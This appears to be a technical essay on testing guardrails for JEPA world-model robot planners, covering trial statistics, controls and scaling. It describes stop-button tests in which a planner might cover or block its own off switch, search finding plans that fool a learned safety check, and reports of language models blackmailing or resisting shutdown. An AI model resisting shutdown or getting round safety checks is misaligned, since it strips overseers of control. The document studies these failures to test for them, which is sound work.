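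The harder test gives the arm another way to protect itself. The recordings might also show that a heavy box in front of the button keeps the hand away, while the guardrail applies only to the cover. The tester counts how often the arm uses the box before and after the guardrail is added. If the arm uses the box more often afterwards, the guardrail has redirected the behaviour instead of removing it. The engineers can then add a term for the box and repeat the test in scenes with a third way for the arm to protect itself. This is a version of the repair experiment that distinguishes LeCun's view from Byrnes's.

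A broader guardrail could restrict the effect instead of listing the methods. At every predicted step, the model would estimate the chance *p* that a person who tried to stop the robot would succeed, and the planner would reject any plan *a* that lowers this chance by more than a small amount δ compared with doing nothing:

$$p_t(\text{do nothing})-p_t(a)\le\delta\quad\text{for all } t$$

This would apply to the box, the cover and methods that nobody listed. It wouldn't penalise the robot for finishing early, because it depends only on whether an attempt to stop the robot would work. But *p* is another learned estimate, so the tester has to run the search at several budgets and check in the simulator whether the plans that pass really leave the button usable.

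In a hierarchical planner, the arm may stall if only the lowest level has a guardrail. The top level may keep choosing a covered button as its next subgoal while the lower level rejects every plan to reach it. A guardrail at the top level prevents this only if that level's embedding still includes information about the button. LeCun's slides show guardrails at every level, and the tester can compare that design with one that has a guardrail only at the lowest level.

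The tester should also count how often the arm presses its own stop button. Thornley's theorem covers causing a stop as well as preventing one, so an agent that does better when stopped will cause the stop. If each step near a hazard adds a penalty, the best-scoring plan may be for the robot to switch itself off.

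## Trial numbers, controls and real robots

A robot that touches the hot plate in 2% of trials has a 13% chance of getting through 100 trials without touching it. A run with no violations therefore sets only an upper limit on the violation rate, and that limit depends on the number of trials.

### What a clean record shows

If the true violation rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no violation in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

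$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

*JEPA-Shield* reports no failures in 288 trials, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. The trials were split evenly across three parking settings, and with only 96 trials in each, the rate in any one setting could be as high as about 3%. A shield that failed in 3% of tractor-trailer trials and never in the other two settings would still complete all 288 trials without a failure about one time in 20.

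To claim with 95% confidence that violations occur in fewer than one in 10,000 trials, the tester needs about 30,000 trials without a violation. If one trial ends in a violation, the tester needs about 47,000 in total. The tester should fix the total in advance, because someone who keeps adding trials until the results support the claim has more than a 5% chance of accepting it when it is false. Such numbers are practical in simulation. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) ran more than 50,000 planning episodes, nearly all of them simulated, for *RoboJEPA*, a study of JEPA world models of different sizes.

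Repeated trials in similar scenes count for less. Suppose a tester runs 10 trials in each of 30 kitchens. If *m* trials share a kitchen and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then *n* trials carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ρ at 0.2, the 300 trials are worth 107, and a clean record gives a bound of 2.8% instead of 1%. If the kitchen alone decides the outcome, they are worth 30 and the bound is 10%. The same caution applies to trained models. *JEPA Policy* (2026) compared robot policies on 15 combinations of task and training checkpoint, but advises against counting these as 15 independent replications, because checkpoints within a task are correlated. Likewise, 30,000 trials with one trained model don't show what a second training run would produce.

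### Concentrating on hard cases

Most kitchen scenes are easy because the plate is nowhere near the robot's path. A simulator can generate the dangerous ones more often and correct for this afterwards:

$$\text{estimated rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{violations}}\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here *p(x)* is how often a scene of type *x* occurs in ordinary use and *q(x)* is how often it occurs in the test. Suppose the plate lies close to the shortest route in 1% of ordinary scenes but in half of 2,000 test scenes. Each violation in such a scene then counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so ten of them give an estimated rate of 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000.

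That estimate assumes that no violations occur in the easy scenes. Even if all 1,000 easy scenes in the test were clean, the upper bound on their violation rate would be 0.3%, or 30 violations in 10,000 ordinary trials. Concentrating on hard scenes therefore saves work only if the tester can rule out violations in the easy ones by other means, for example because the plate is beyond the arm's reach. In that case, 300 clean trials in the hard scenes are enough, since a rate below 1% in 1% of scenes is below one in 10,000 overall. If the hard scenes turn out to make up 5% of real kitchens, the bound rises to five in 10,000.

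The simulator can also restart runs from near misses. Suppose 10% of runs come within 6 centimetres of the plate, 5% of runs restarted from there come within 4 centimetres, and 2% of runs restarted from those states come within the forbidden 2 centimetres. The overall rate is then 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, again one in 10,000. Each step happens often enough to measure, but the planner or the scene must be random enough for restarted runs to differ.

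Neither method gives a rate for scenes that a program arranged to defeat the planner, like the positions that beat KataGo, so the tester should report results from those scenes separately.

### Controls

The same planner also has to run without the guardrail. If it touches the plate in only 2% of those runs, 96 trials with the guardrail and no contact are little evidence that the guardrail works, because the planner would have a 14% chance of completing 96 trials without touching the plate even if it had no guardrail.

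Tests should report task success alongside the violation rate, because a robot that never moves violates nothing. *JEPA-Shield* classes every trial as a success, unsafe, or a safe failure, in which the vehicle broke no rule but didn't park. It compares the unshielded JEPA planner with GR00T N1.7, a pretrained NVIDIA policy that turns camera images and goal information directly into movements and that was trained further on the parking task. In tractor-trailer trials, GR00T was unsafe less often than the planner (about 26% of trials, compared with 34.4%), but it also parked far less often (3.1%, compared with 60.4%). The other 70.8% of GR00T's trials were safe failures.

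Some test hazards should differ from those in training. In the car task, GR00T parked every time it replayed situations from its training data, but in new scenarios it parked in 15.6% of trials and was unsafe in 77.1%. A guardrail probe that learned from round black plates could likewise fail on a square red one. The tester can start with new positions, then change the plate's appearance, and finally use a different kind of hazard, such as a pan of hot oil, because only that last step tests whether the probe has learned anything about heat.

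The final test also needs scenes and random seeds that nobody used to tune the guardrail. Suppose an engineer tries 20 penalty weights, each with a true violation rate of 3%, for 100 trials each. If the results are independent, there is a 62% chance that at least one weight shows no violations. Testing that weight on another 100 scenes would usually reveal some. For the same reason, the tester should train several world models from different seeds and report the results for all of them.

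### Agreeing on the criteria

The tester should agree on the thresholds with both sides before the first run. *JEPA-Shield* defines task success precisely, as a final position within 0.8 metres of the goal and a heading within 15 degrees. A guardrail test needs equally precise definitions of what counts as a violation, which search budgets to compare, and which repairs engineers may make between rounds.

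Suppose both sides agree that a rise in the false-safe rate from 5% to 10% would support the critics. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, the tester needs about 430 plans rated safe at each budget. With 200 at each budget, the chance is about 50%. Using the same starting states at both budgets helps because it removes some of the variation between scenes.

A flat curve, which would support LeCun, is harder to establish. To show that a 5% rate hasn't risen by more than one percentage point, the tester needs about 5,900 plans at each budget. The lack of a significant rise in a small experiment doesn't show that the curve is flat, so the agreement should include a third verdict, "undecided", for results between the two thresholds.

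Both sides should also accept the set-up in advance. Otherwise LeCun's side could blame a failure on bad labels, and the critics could dismiss a success because the planner was too weak to exploit anything. The checks on labels, images and search should therefore come first, and what each side accepts should be recorded in writing.

### V-JEPA 2-AC on real arms

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested their model, V-JEPA 2-AC, on Franka arms in two labs, neither of which appears in its training data. Both robots used the same model weights, and each used a single camera. The table gives success rates over 10 trials per task in each lab, along with the two-lab average for Octo, a policy that learned by imitating recorded movements.

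| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 1 | V-JEPA 2-AC, lab 2 | Octo, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Move a held cup | 90% | 60% | 15% |
| Move a held box | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 80% | 50% | 10% |

Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, so the difference between the labs on the last task could be due to chance. If the tester had counted violations and found none in ten trials, the true violation rate could still have been as high as 26%.

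For the pick-and-place tasks, the robot also received pictures of two intermediate stages. It worked toward a picture of the grasped object for 4 steps, then a picture of the object near its destination for 10, and then the final picture for 4. These intermediate pictures explain why the same model could place a cup here but failed all 50 cup trials in the later hierarchical-planning experiment, where it received only a picture of the finished task.

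The planner planned only one move ahead. Assran and colleagues found this sufficient for their tasks, and longer horizons took more planning time. A guardrail in this planner would check the next move but not whether the arm was heading into a position with no safe way out. At 16 seconds per action, the 18 steps of a pick-and-place trial need almost 5 minutes of planning. Someone could put a hand in the arm's path during those 16 seconds, after the camera had taken the picture used for planning.

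The results depend on the camera's position. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from the image which direction is forward, often without seeing the robot's base. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand and kept the one that worked best. To measure the problem, they then moved the camera around the table, recorded 200 random movements at each position, and compared these with the movements the model inferred from the images. The directions the model inferred rotated almost in proportion to the camera's position. Its average error was about 1.6 centimetres on movements of about 5 centimetres.

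A rotation error of 12 degrees would shift a 10-centimetre move sideways by about 2 centimetres, which is the whole clearance in the kitchen example. Since the error is mostly a rotation, Assran and colleagues suggest that a robot could make random movements, calculate the rotation and correct for it. They didn't do this in their experiments, but the error is a good example of the debuggable faults LeCun has in mind. A guardrail test should use several camera positions, with and without the correction.

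It is unclear whether an independent group has repeated these experiments on real arms. Zholus and colleagues tested newer models on a Franka arm, but their team includes several of V-JEPA 2's developers. The other results come from simulation and are mixed. Jia and colleagues' kitchen tasks and the unsuccessful reimplementation of hierarchical planning used V-JEPA 2-AC. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports 35.2% success for a planner built on its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, and 86.1% for the paper's own design.

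### Which tests can move to hardware

Some tests don't require the robot to move. The tester can feed recorded images and actions to the model and compare its predictions with what happened next. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) did this for a version of DINO-WM, using 192 one-step transitions from 15 recordings of a Franka arm picking up, pushing and folding objects. Transitions within a recording are related, so these 192 provide less evidence than 192 independent transitions would.

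The tester can use a cold plate with a working red lamp, soft objects, and a mug of dry rice instead of coffee. If the joint sensors show that the gripper has come within 2 centimetres of the plate, that counts as a violation, and the arm can safely continue. For the stop-button test, the button on the table can end the trial in software while a person outside the arm's reach holds a separate emergency stop. Nobody should put a hand near the arm to test the guardrail.

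Time is the main constraint. With V-JEPA 2-AC's usual 10 rounds of search on one graphics card, planning 300 pick-and-place trials takes 24 hours, not counting the time to move the robot or reset the table. With 60 rounds, it takes six days. Comparing five versions of the planner at both settings would take 35 days. Recording 30,000 clean trials of a single version would take 100 days, even with 10 rounds.

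More graphics cards shorten planning time. Zholus and colleagues connected their arm to a computing cluster and planned five steps ahead in several seconds, even with a model of 8 billion parameters. Their planner evaluated about 41,000 candidate plans each time it replanned, five times V-JEPA 2-AC's usual number. But the arm still carries out one plan at a time, and someone has to put the objects back between trials.

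Real trials are therefore more useful for checking the simulator than for proving that violations are rare. If the simulator predicts violations in 2% of trials, 300 real trials should produce about 6 violations. If they produce 30, the simulator leaves out something important, and its 30,000 trials without a violation can't support a claim about the real kitchen.

### From weak planners to strong ones

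Even if the robot stays within its guardrails, a critic could object that testing a weak planner shows little about a strong one. V-JEPA 2-AC plans one move ahead and grasps a box in a quarter of its attempts, so it may stay within a guardrail only because it can't find a way around it. LeCun's side could object to a failed test because a better model might not have made the same mistake.

A trend answers both objections better than a single result. *RoboJEPA* shows how to measure one. Zholus and colleagues trained predictors of eight sizes, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on 23 robot datasets. All of them used the frozen encoder from Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues' *V-JEPA 2.1* (2026). They found that prediction error *L* on held-out recordings depends on training compute *C*, the number of calculations used in training, as

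$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma\ln C}$$

*E* is the error that would remain however much compute they added, and the other constants determine how quickly the error approaches *E*. They fitted the curve to models of up to 2 billion parameters and used it to predict the results of the two larger models. The predictions were off by about 0.0006 on real-robot data, where *E* is about 0.2. A simpler curve was off by more than three times as much.

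A tester could do the same for the false-safe rate, since Zholus and colleagues are releasing all their models. Prediction error can't stand in for it, because they measured that error on recorded movements, not on plans a search had selected. The tester should vary search and training together. Suppose the false-safe rate *r* depends on the number of candidate plans *N* and on training compute as

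$$r\approx k\,\frac{N^a}{C^b}$$

If ten times as much search raises the rate by 50% and ten times as much training halves it, increasing both tenfold multiplies the rate by 0.75, and stronger systems become safer. If ten times as much search triples the rate instead, increasing both tenfold multiplies it by 1.5. So the disagreement about search is partly about whether *b* is larger than *a*, which nobody appears to have measured.

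| What the tester increases | Would count for LeCun | Would count for the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Search budget | The false-safe rate stays flat | It rises, and still rises after repairs |
| Planning horizon | The rate stays flat, and the arm leaves the stop button alone | The rate rises, or the arm starts to cover the button |
| Training data | The rate also falls for hazards the new data doesn't show | It falls only for hazards the new data shows |
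| Model size | The rate falls below the agreed limit at every search budget | It levels off above the limit, or the arm finds more routes that no guardrail covers |

So far, the trends reported for real robot arms are in task success. Zholus and colleagues planned 30 trials for each model and task, but some of their object-lift percentages, such as 2%, can't come from 30 trials.

| Model size | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick up and place |
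|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Grasping and lifting clearly improve with model size, but the change from 17% to 27% for pick-and-place could be chance. Models with at least 2 billion parameters were also safer in that they kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. This supports LeCun's expectation that better models will have fewer ordinary accidents, but there was no guardrail to test.

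In one of their simulated tasks, which comes close to a guardrail test, the arm had to get around a coffee machine to reach its goal. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters mostly got stuck on the wrong side, while larger ones learned to go around. The score measured only progress toward the goal, so an arm that scraped past the machine could score as well as one that kept clear. Adding a guardrail around the machine and counting contacts would give the missing trend for all eight model sizes.

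### Where a trend can break

In another simulated task, the arm had to push an object across a counter. No model succeeded until training compute reached about 10²² operations. A tester who had only the smaller models would have seen a success rate of zero and predicted that larger ones would fail too.

Sliding a pan in front of a wall switch also requires pushing. A planner that can't push objects will never block the switch that way, so its lack of violations doesn't show whether the first model that can push will block it. Extrapolation is therefore least reliable for the critics' most worrying prediction, that better models will find more routes around the guardrails.

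A trend measured with one encoder or training method also may not hold with another. When the models were trained to predict only two steps from their own output, the 300-million-parameter model was better at getting around the coffee machine than the billion-parameter one. When Zholus and colleagues raised this to ten steps and added sharper images late in training, success followed compute closely. They also found early on that larger predictors improved reliably with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder but not with the V-JEPA 2 encoder.

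A tester can get some warning by comparing plan scores as well as recording success and failure. In the stop-button test, every model can score the handwritten direct plan and the one that covers the button. If the direct plan's advantage shrinks steadily as the models grow, the tester can estimate when it will disappear before any arm has touched the cover. The estimate fails if the larger model learns something the smaller ones lacked entirely, such as what the cover does. Each model that gains a new ability therefore needs its own guardrail and stop-button tests, regardless of the earlier trend.

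## Why the full tests have not been run

Nobody appears to have run all of these tests on a single planner. Researchers have run many of them separately, on different models and usually to answer other questions.

*Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) adds a guardrail to INTACT, a controller built on LeWM that turns the current image and a goal image into a plan without searching. The guardrail is a small network that uses the predicted embeddings to estimate the risk that the plan breaks a rule. The robot carries out the plan unless the network raises an alarm, in which case CEM searches for the most similar plan that the network rates safe. In simulation, the share of runs with a violation fell from 21.5% to 2.3% in TwoRoom, from 84.5% to 37.8% in Reacher and from 50% to 8.6% in PointMaze.

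*Pixels to Proofs* (2026), the source of the SLS² method, also uses LeWM to plan with calibrated safety margins. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) uses a DINO-WM model to filter the actions of a real robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. The tests most similar to the stop-button test use language models, such as the seven in *ShutdownMod* (2026).

| Test | Status | By whom and on which model | Still missing |
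|---|---|---|---|
| Does the embedding record the hazard? | Run | Kim and colleagues on a Dreamer-type and a DINO-WM-type model; Mootz and colleagues on a JEPA | V-JEPA 2's encoder |
| Replacing learned parts with true ones | Partly run | You and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues, on LeWM | Violations (they measured goals reached) |
| Executing the plan after every round of search | Run without a guardrail | Tian and colleagues on DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC |
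| Planning with a guardrail | Run | *JEPA-Shield* and *Pixels to Proofs* on LeWM; Deng and colleagues on INTACT | V-JEPA 2-AC |
| False-safe rate as the search grows | Partly run | Younger, at two budgets, on a small JEPA with lidar | Any planner that works from camera images |
| Repairing a guardrail and testing it again | Not found | None | Any JEPA planner |
| Stop button | Not found | *ShutdownMod* and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran related tests on language models | Any world-model planner |
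| Trend across model sizes | Partly run | Zholus and colleagues, on eight sizes of JEPA | Violations (they measured success) |
| Guardrail on a real arm | Partly run | Nakamura and colleagues, and *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, on DINO-WM-type models | V-JEPA 2-AC, and a planner that searches for its actions |

The survey by Wang and colleagues, which cites 163 works and covers research available through September 2026, finds similar gaps. Studies of world models often report prediction quality or reward without showing which prediction changed a plan. Studies of planners report reward and cost but don't keep the alternative futures the planner compared. Tests of behaviour count collisions without recording what the model predicted. In the kitchen, one study might measure how well the model predicts a slipping mug and another how often the gripper touches the plate,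 but neither would show that a prediction error caused the gripper to touch the plate.

Wang and colleagues recommend varying the number of candidate plans and the planning horizon, then reporting how often the robot exceeds its risk limit. This would cover most of the central experiment, but in late 2026 it was still only a recommendation. They also name five directions for future research, including better runtime checks and common evaluation standards, but none addresses whether a planner will act to avoid being switched off. Their survey covers a structured selection of the research, not all of it, so tests it doesn't include may exist.

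### What developers measure

The developers of these planners mostly report how often the robot reaches its goal, as Zhou and colleagues did for DINO-WM and Assran and colleagues did for V-JEPA 2-AC. Tian and colleagues note that most work on latent planners measures success over a whole episode with replanning. The released planners had no guardrail, so their developers had no violations to count.

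If a developer reports only how often a robot reaches its goal, a planner that usually breaks a rule along the way can look good. In Deng and colleagues' version of Reacher, INTACT without the guardrail reached the goal in 81.5% of runs, but reached it without breaking a rule in only 8.5%.

Ordinary development work already comes close to the missing experiment. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) tested 32 search settings per task, varying the number of candidates and the rounds of refinement, and measured success and planning time. Each plan took about 10 to 17 milliseconds. If the tasks had included a forbidden zone and a guardrail, the same tests could have shown whether the false-safe rate rises with more search.

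This focus on success is well documented, but the following explanation for it is inferred. Developers can use success rates to compare a new planner with older ones on the same tasks, but they couldn't compare violation rates until other groups reported them too.

Commercial priorities may also help explain why the full tests have not been run. *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* (Becher, 2026) describes LeCun leaving Meta as the company put billions of dollars into language models. Its main investment was therefore moving away from systems like V-JEPA 2-AC, which it had developed. Several of V-JEPA 2's developers still publish on it, and their work includes the study of eight model sizes.

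AMI Labs, LeCun's new company, has a more direct interest in guardrails. It plans to develop applications "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter", including industrial process control, robotics and healthcare, and to share its work through open publications and open source. But Becher reports that Alex LeBrun, the company's chief executive, expected to need about a year from the January 2026 launch to get the first technology ready for products. The company may therefore have had little to test for most of 2026.

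AMI Labs may also have run tests that it hasn't published. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch report, describes AMI Labs and similar companies as secretive about their progress. The summary gives no details of what they are withholding, so it is weak evidence about safety tests. Still, the table covers only published work, and a company that sells robots to factories would have good reasons to test them privately.

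### What safety researchers test

Researchers who worry about self-preservation have mostly tested language models. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) attributes this to language-model agents being the first widely accessible systems powerful enough for detailed tests of whether different goals lead to the same instrumental subgoals.

These researchers also have less reason to build a robot simulation in which misbehaviour might never appear, because they can already observe it in language models. According to the same paper, Anthropic found blackmail or similar behaviour in every model it tested, including other companies' models. Palisade, a research group, found that models from several developers resisted shutdown at different rates, with Grok 4 resisting the most.

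The methods don't transfer easily either. *ShutdownMod* takes a recorded task, such as repairing software, and inserts a shutdown request into the text the model reads. The model can verify the request by checking a signature, and the researchers record whether it stops and what reasons it gives. V-JEPA 2-AC doesn't read text or give reasons, so testing it requires a purpose-built simulation.

Bengio, one of LeCun's most prominent critics, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop an alternative, his Scientist AI. Building an alternative makes sense if he is right that goal-driven planners are a dangerous design, but it doesn't test those planners.

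At least one paper states this reason for studying language models, but the claim that it kept researchers from testing JEPA planners is an inference. The reason also explains only part of the table, because testing whether more search defeats a guardrail requires expertise in robot planning more than in alignment, and robotics groups already have that expertise.

### Whether the planners are too weak

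A researcher might also skip these tests because today's planners can do too little for the results to matter. In *JEPA-Shield*'s parking simulations, LeWM with its original search reached at least 96.9% of goals about a metre away, but 30% to 33% of those 2.4 metres away and at most 21% of those 4 metres away. The tests at each distance used different recordings, so distance may not explain the whole decline. Even so, a planner that misses most goals four metres away is unlikely to prepare for someone pressing a button a minute later.

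That is a reasonable excuse for not running the long version of the stop-button test, but not for skipping the guardrail tests or the short version, in which the hand appears three steps before the press. Even a weak planner can hit a wall. In the TwoRoom runs that Deng and colleagues recorded, LeWM without a guardrail reached 78% of its goals and broke a rule in 65% of runs. Violations are frequent enough to measure whether a guardrail helps and whether the help lasts as the search grows.

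No source among those described here gives weakness as a reason for leaving the tests out, so this explanation too is an inference.

### Different guardrails, different failures

Two groups that report a working guardrail may mean different things. LeCun's slides describe a penalty, Agrawal and colleagues use a picture of what to avoid, *JEPA-Shield* uses a geometric check with a safe way to stop, and Deng and colleagues use a network's risk estimate with a fixed threshold. The failure of one is weak evidence about the others.

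The groups also count failures differently. Kim and colleagues counted overheated wax and spilled rice, and *JEPA-Shield* counted events such as collisions and jackknifing. For Deng and colleagues, a command to drive into a wall can count as a violation even if the simulator lets the robot slide along the wall and reach the goal. In one of their checks, INTACT reached 67.7% of TwoRoom goals when the robot could slide along walls, but 39% when it had to stop at first contact.

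The same behaviour can pass or fail a test depending on whether violations are counted by run or by step. Suppose a robot makes 100 runs of 50 steps each. In 10 of the runs the gripper spends 5 steps too close to the hot plate, and the other 90 runs have no violations. The violation rate is then 10% by run and 1% by step.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 10% |
| Steps with a violation | 1% |
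| Average cost per run, at 1 per violating step | 0.5 |

SafeDreamer allowed an average cost of 2 per run on its image-based tasks. This robot would easily meet that limit, even though it would endanger someone in one in ten runs. Wang and colleagues warn that a violation rate has no stable meaning unless the report also gives the constraint, the horizon and the denominator.

These documented differences make results hard to combine. A single group can still run a test by choosing one definition and applying it at every search budget, but without agreement on the definition, one side could reject the result.

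### Cost

The published experiments needed few people and little equipment. Tian and two colleagues, at Zhejiang University and Hong Kong Polytechnic University, worked with released models. Deng's group, also at Zhejiang, measured violations on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. They tested each of their main methods on 9,189 runs across five tasks. A basic comparison of the false-safe rate at two search budgets could take less than a tenth as many runs, although each run at the larger budget would take longer.

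Labels are also easy to get in simulation. *JEPA-Shield* trained on about 12,400 to 13,000 recorded episodes per parking setting, and the simulator marked the unsafe areas. On a real arm, someone has to add sensors or label the recordings by hand.

Large models can also be too slow for a filter on a moving robot. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, a filter that ran DINO-WM for every candidate action couldn't evaluate 50 or more candidates on a graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. A version that scored actions without running the world model handled thousands in about 10 milliseconds. In a simulation, the tester can pause the robot and evaluate the candidates in batches, so this limit mainly affects hardware tests.

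The resources required are therefore a poor explanation for the missing simulated tests. They better explain the missing tests of V-JEPA 2-AC on real arms, where comparing a few versions takes weeks. Money was probably not the obstacle for AMI Labs, which according to Becher was discussing a $500 million funding round when it launched.

Lack of time may explain the missing tests better than money does. LeWM, the planner in most of the guardrail tests, appeared only in March 2026, and several groups had added guardrails to it before the end of the year. But lack of time can't be the full explanation, because DINO-WM has been available since late 2024 and V-JEPA 2-AC since 2025.

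### Who would gain from a result

Neither LeCun's company nor his critics have much to gain from running the tests. If a planner crossed its guardrail, the company would have a problem with customers, while a clean record on a toy task wouldn't persuade the critics. The critics would learn little about powerful systems if a small planner failed, and their case would be weaker if it stayed within its guardrail. LeCun also has little reason to research the question if he has "zero concerns" about human extinction, as the headline of Forlini's article says, though that doesn't mean he is unconcerned about smaller harms such as a burnt hand.

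All of this is inferred from the two positions. No document shows that anyone avoided a test because of how it might turn out, and there is evidence against that explanation. LeCun co-authored two papers with results that are awkward for his own architecture. The 2022 paper shows that JEPA encoders can fail to encode a moving dot, and the 2026 paper proves that ideal training can erase the unstable part of a robot's state. Academic researchers can also build a reputation by finding a flaw in a popular method, as Tian and colleagues did with CEM, so some incentives favor testing.

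### The groups that did test guardrails

Most of the partial tests were run by people who want to stop robots from hitting or spilling things. *JEPA-Shield*'s team came from robotics, aerospace and computer engineering departments at the universities of Michigan and Illinois, and from Toyota's North American research arm. They tested how far image-based planning reaches, whether trained policies cope with new car parks, what each part of the shield contributes, and whether a realistic scene changes the results. These are sensible questions for research on parking a trailer.

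The practical interest also shapes which problems a group tries to solve. Deng and colleagues had to deal with a guardrail that kept the robot safe by making it stand still. Suppose the original plan moves the gripper 4 centimetres straight into an obstacle. The safe action closest to that plan is to stop, which changes the movement by 4² = 16, while moving 2 centimetres along the obstacle changes it by 4² + 2² = 20. They added a second term for the change in the length of the movement:

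$$d(u,u_0)=\lVert u-u_0\rVert^2+\big(\lVert u\rVert-\lVert u_0\rVert\big)^2$$

Here *u₀* is the original movement and *u* is its replacement. Stopping now gives a total of 16 + 16 = 32 and moving along the obstacle gives 20 + 4 = 24, so the robot chooses the lower total and goes around. A comparison on PointMaze changed only this rule for choosing the final plan. The robot stood still about a third as often and reached its goal safely in 75.8% of runs, up from 72.1%, but the share of runs with a violation rose from 7.6% to 9.1%.

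A group with this aim will normally choose a search budget at which its method works and compare the method with others. It has no practical reason to keep enlarging the search until the guardrail breaks, or to test whether the robot would protect itself from being switched off. This account of the groups' motives is also an inference, but it fits the questions they chose.

Some of their results still bear on the disputed question. On Reacher, Deng and colleagues' risk network caught 94.9% of hazardous candidate plans in an offline test, but 37.8% of runs with the guardrail included a violation. A run contains many decisions, so small miss rates add up. The search may also have used its fallback when it found no plan that the network rated safe, or it may have selected hazardous plans that the network rated safe. Counting these false-safe plans separately would show how much they contributed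 to the violations.

They also limited how often the safety search could run. On PointMaze, running it on every alarm instead of capping it at 50% lowered the share of runs with a violation from 15.9% to 9.1%, although more runs ended before the robot reached its goal. The drop in violations favours LeCun's side, but the cap changes only how often the search runs. Each search still evaluates 385 plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether a search ten times as large would find more plans that the risk network wrongly rates safe.
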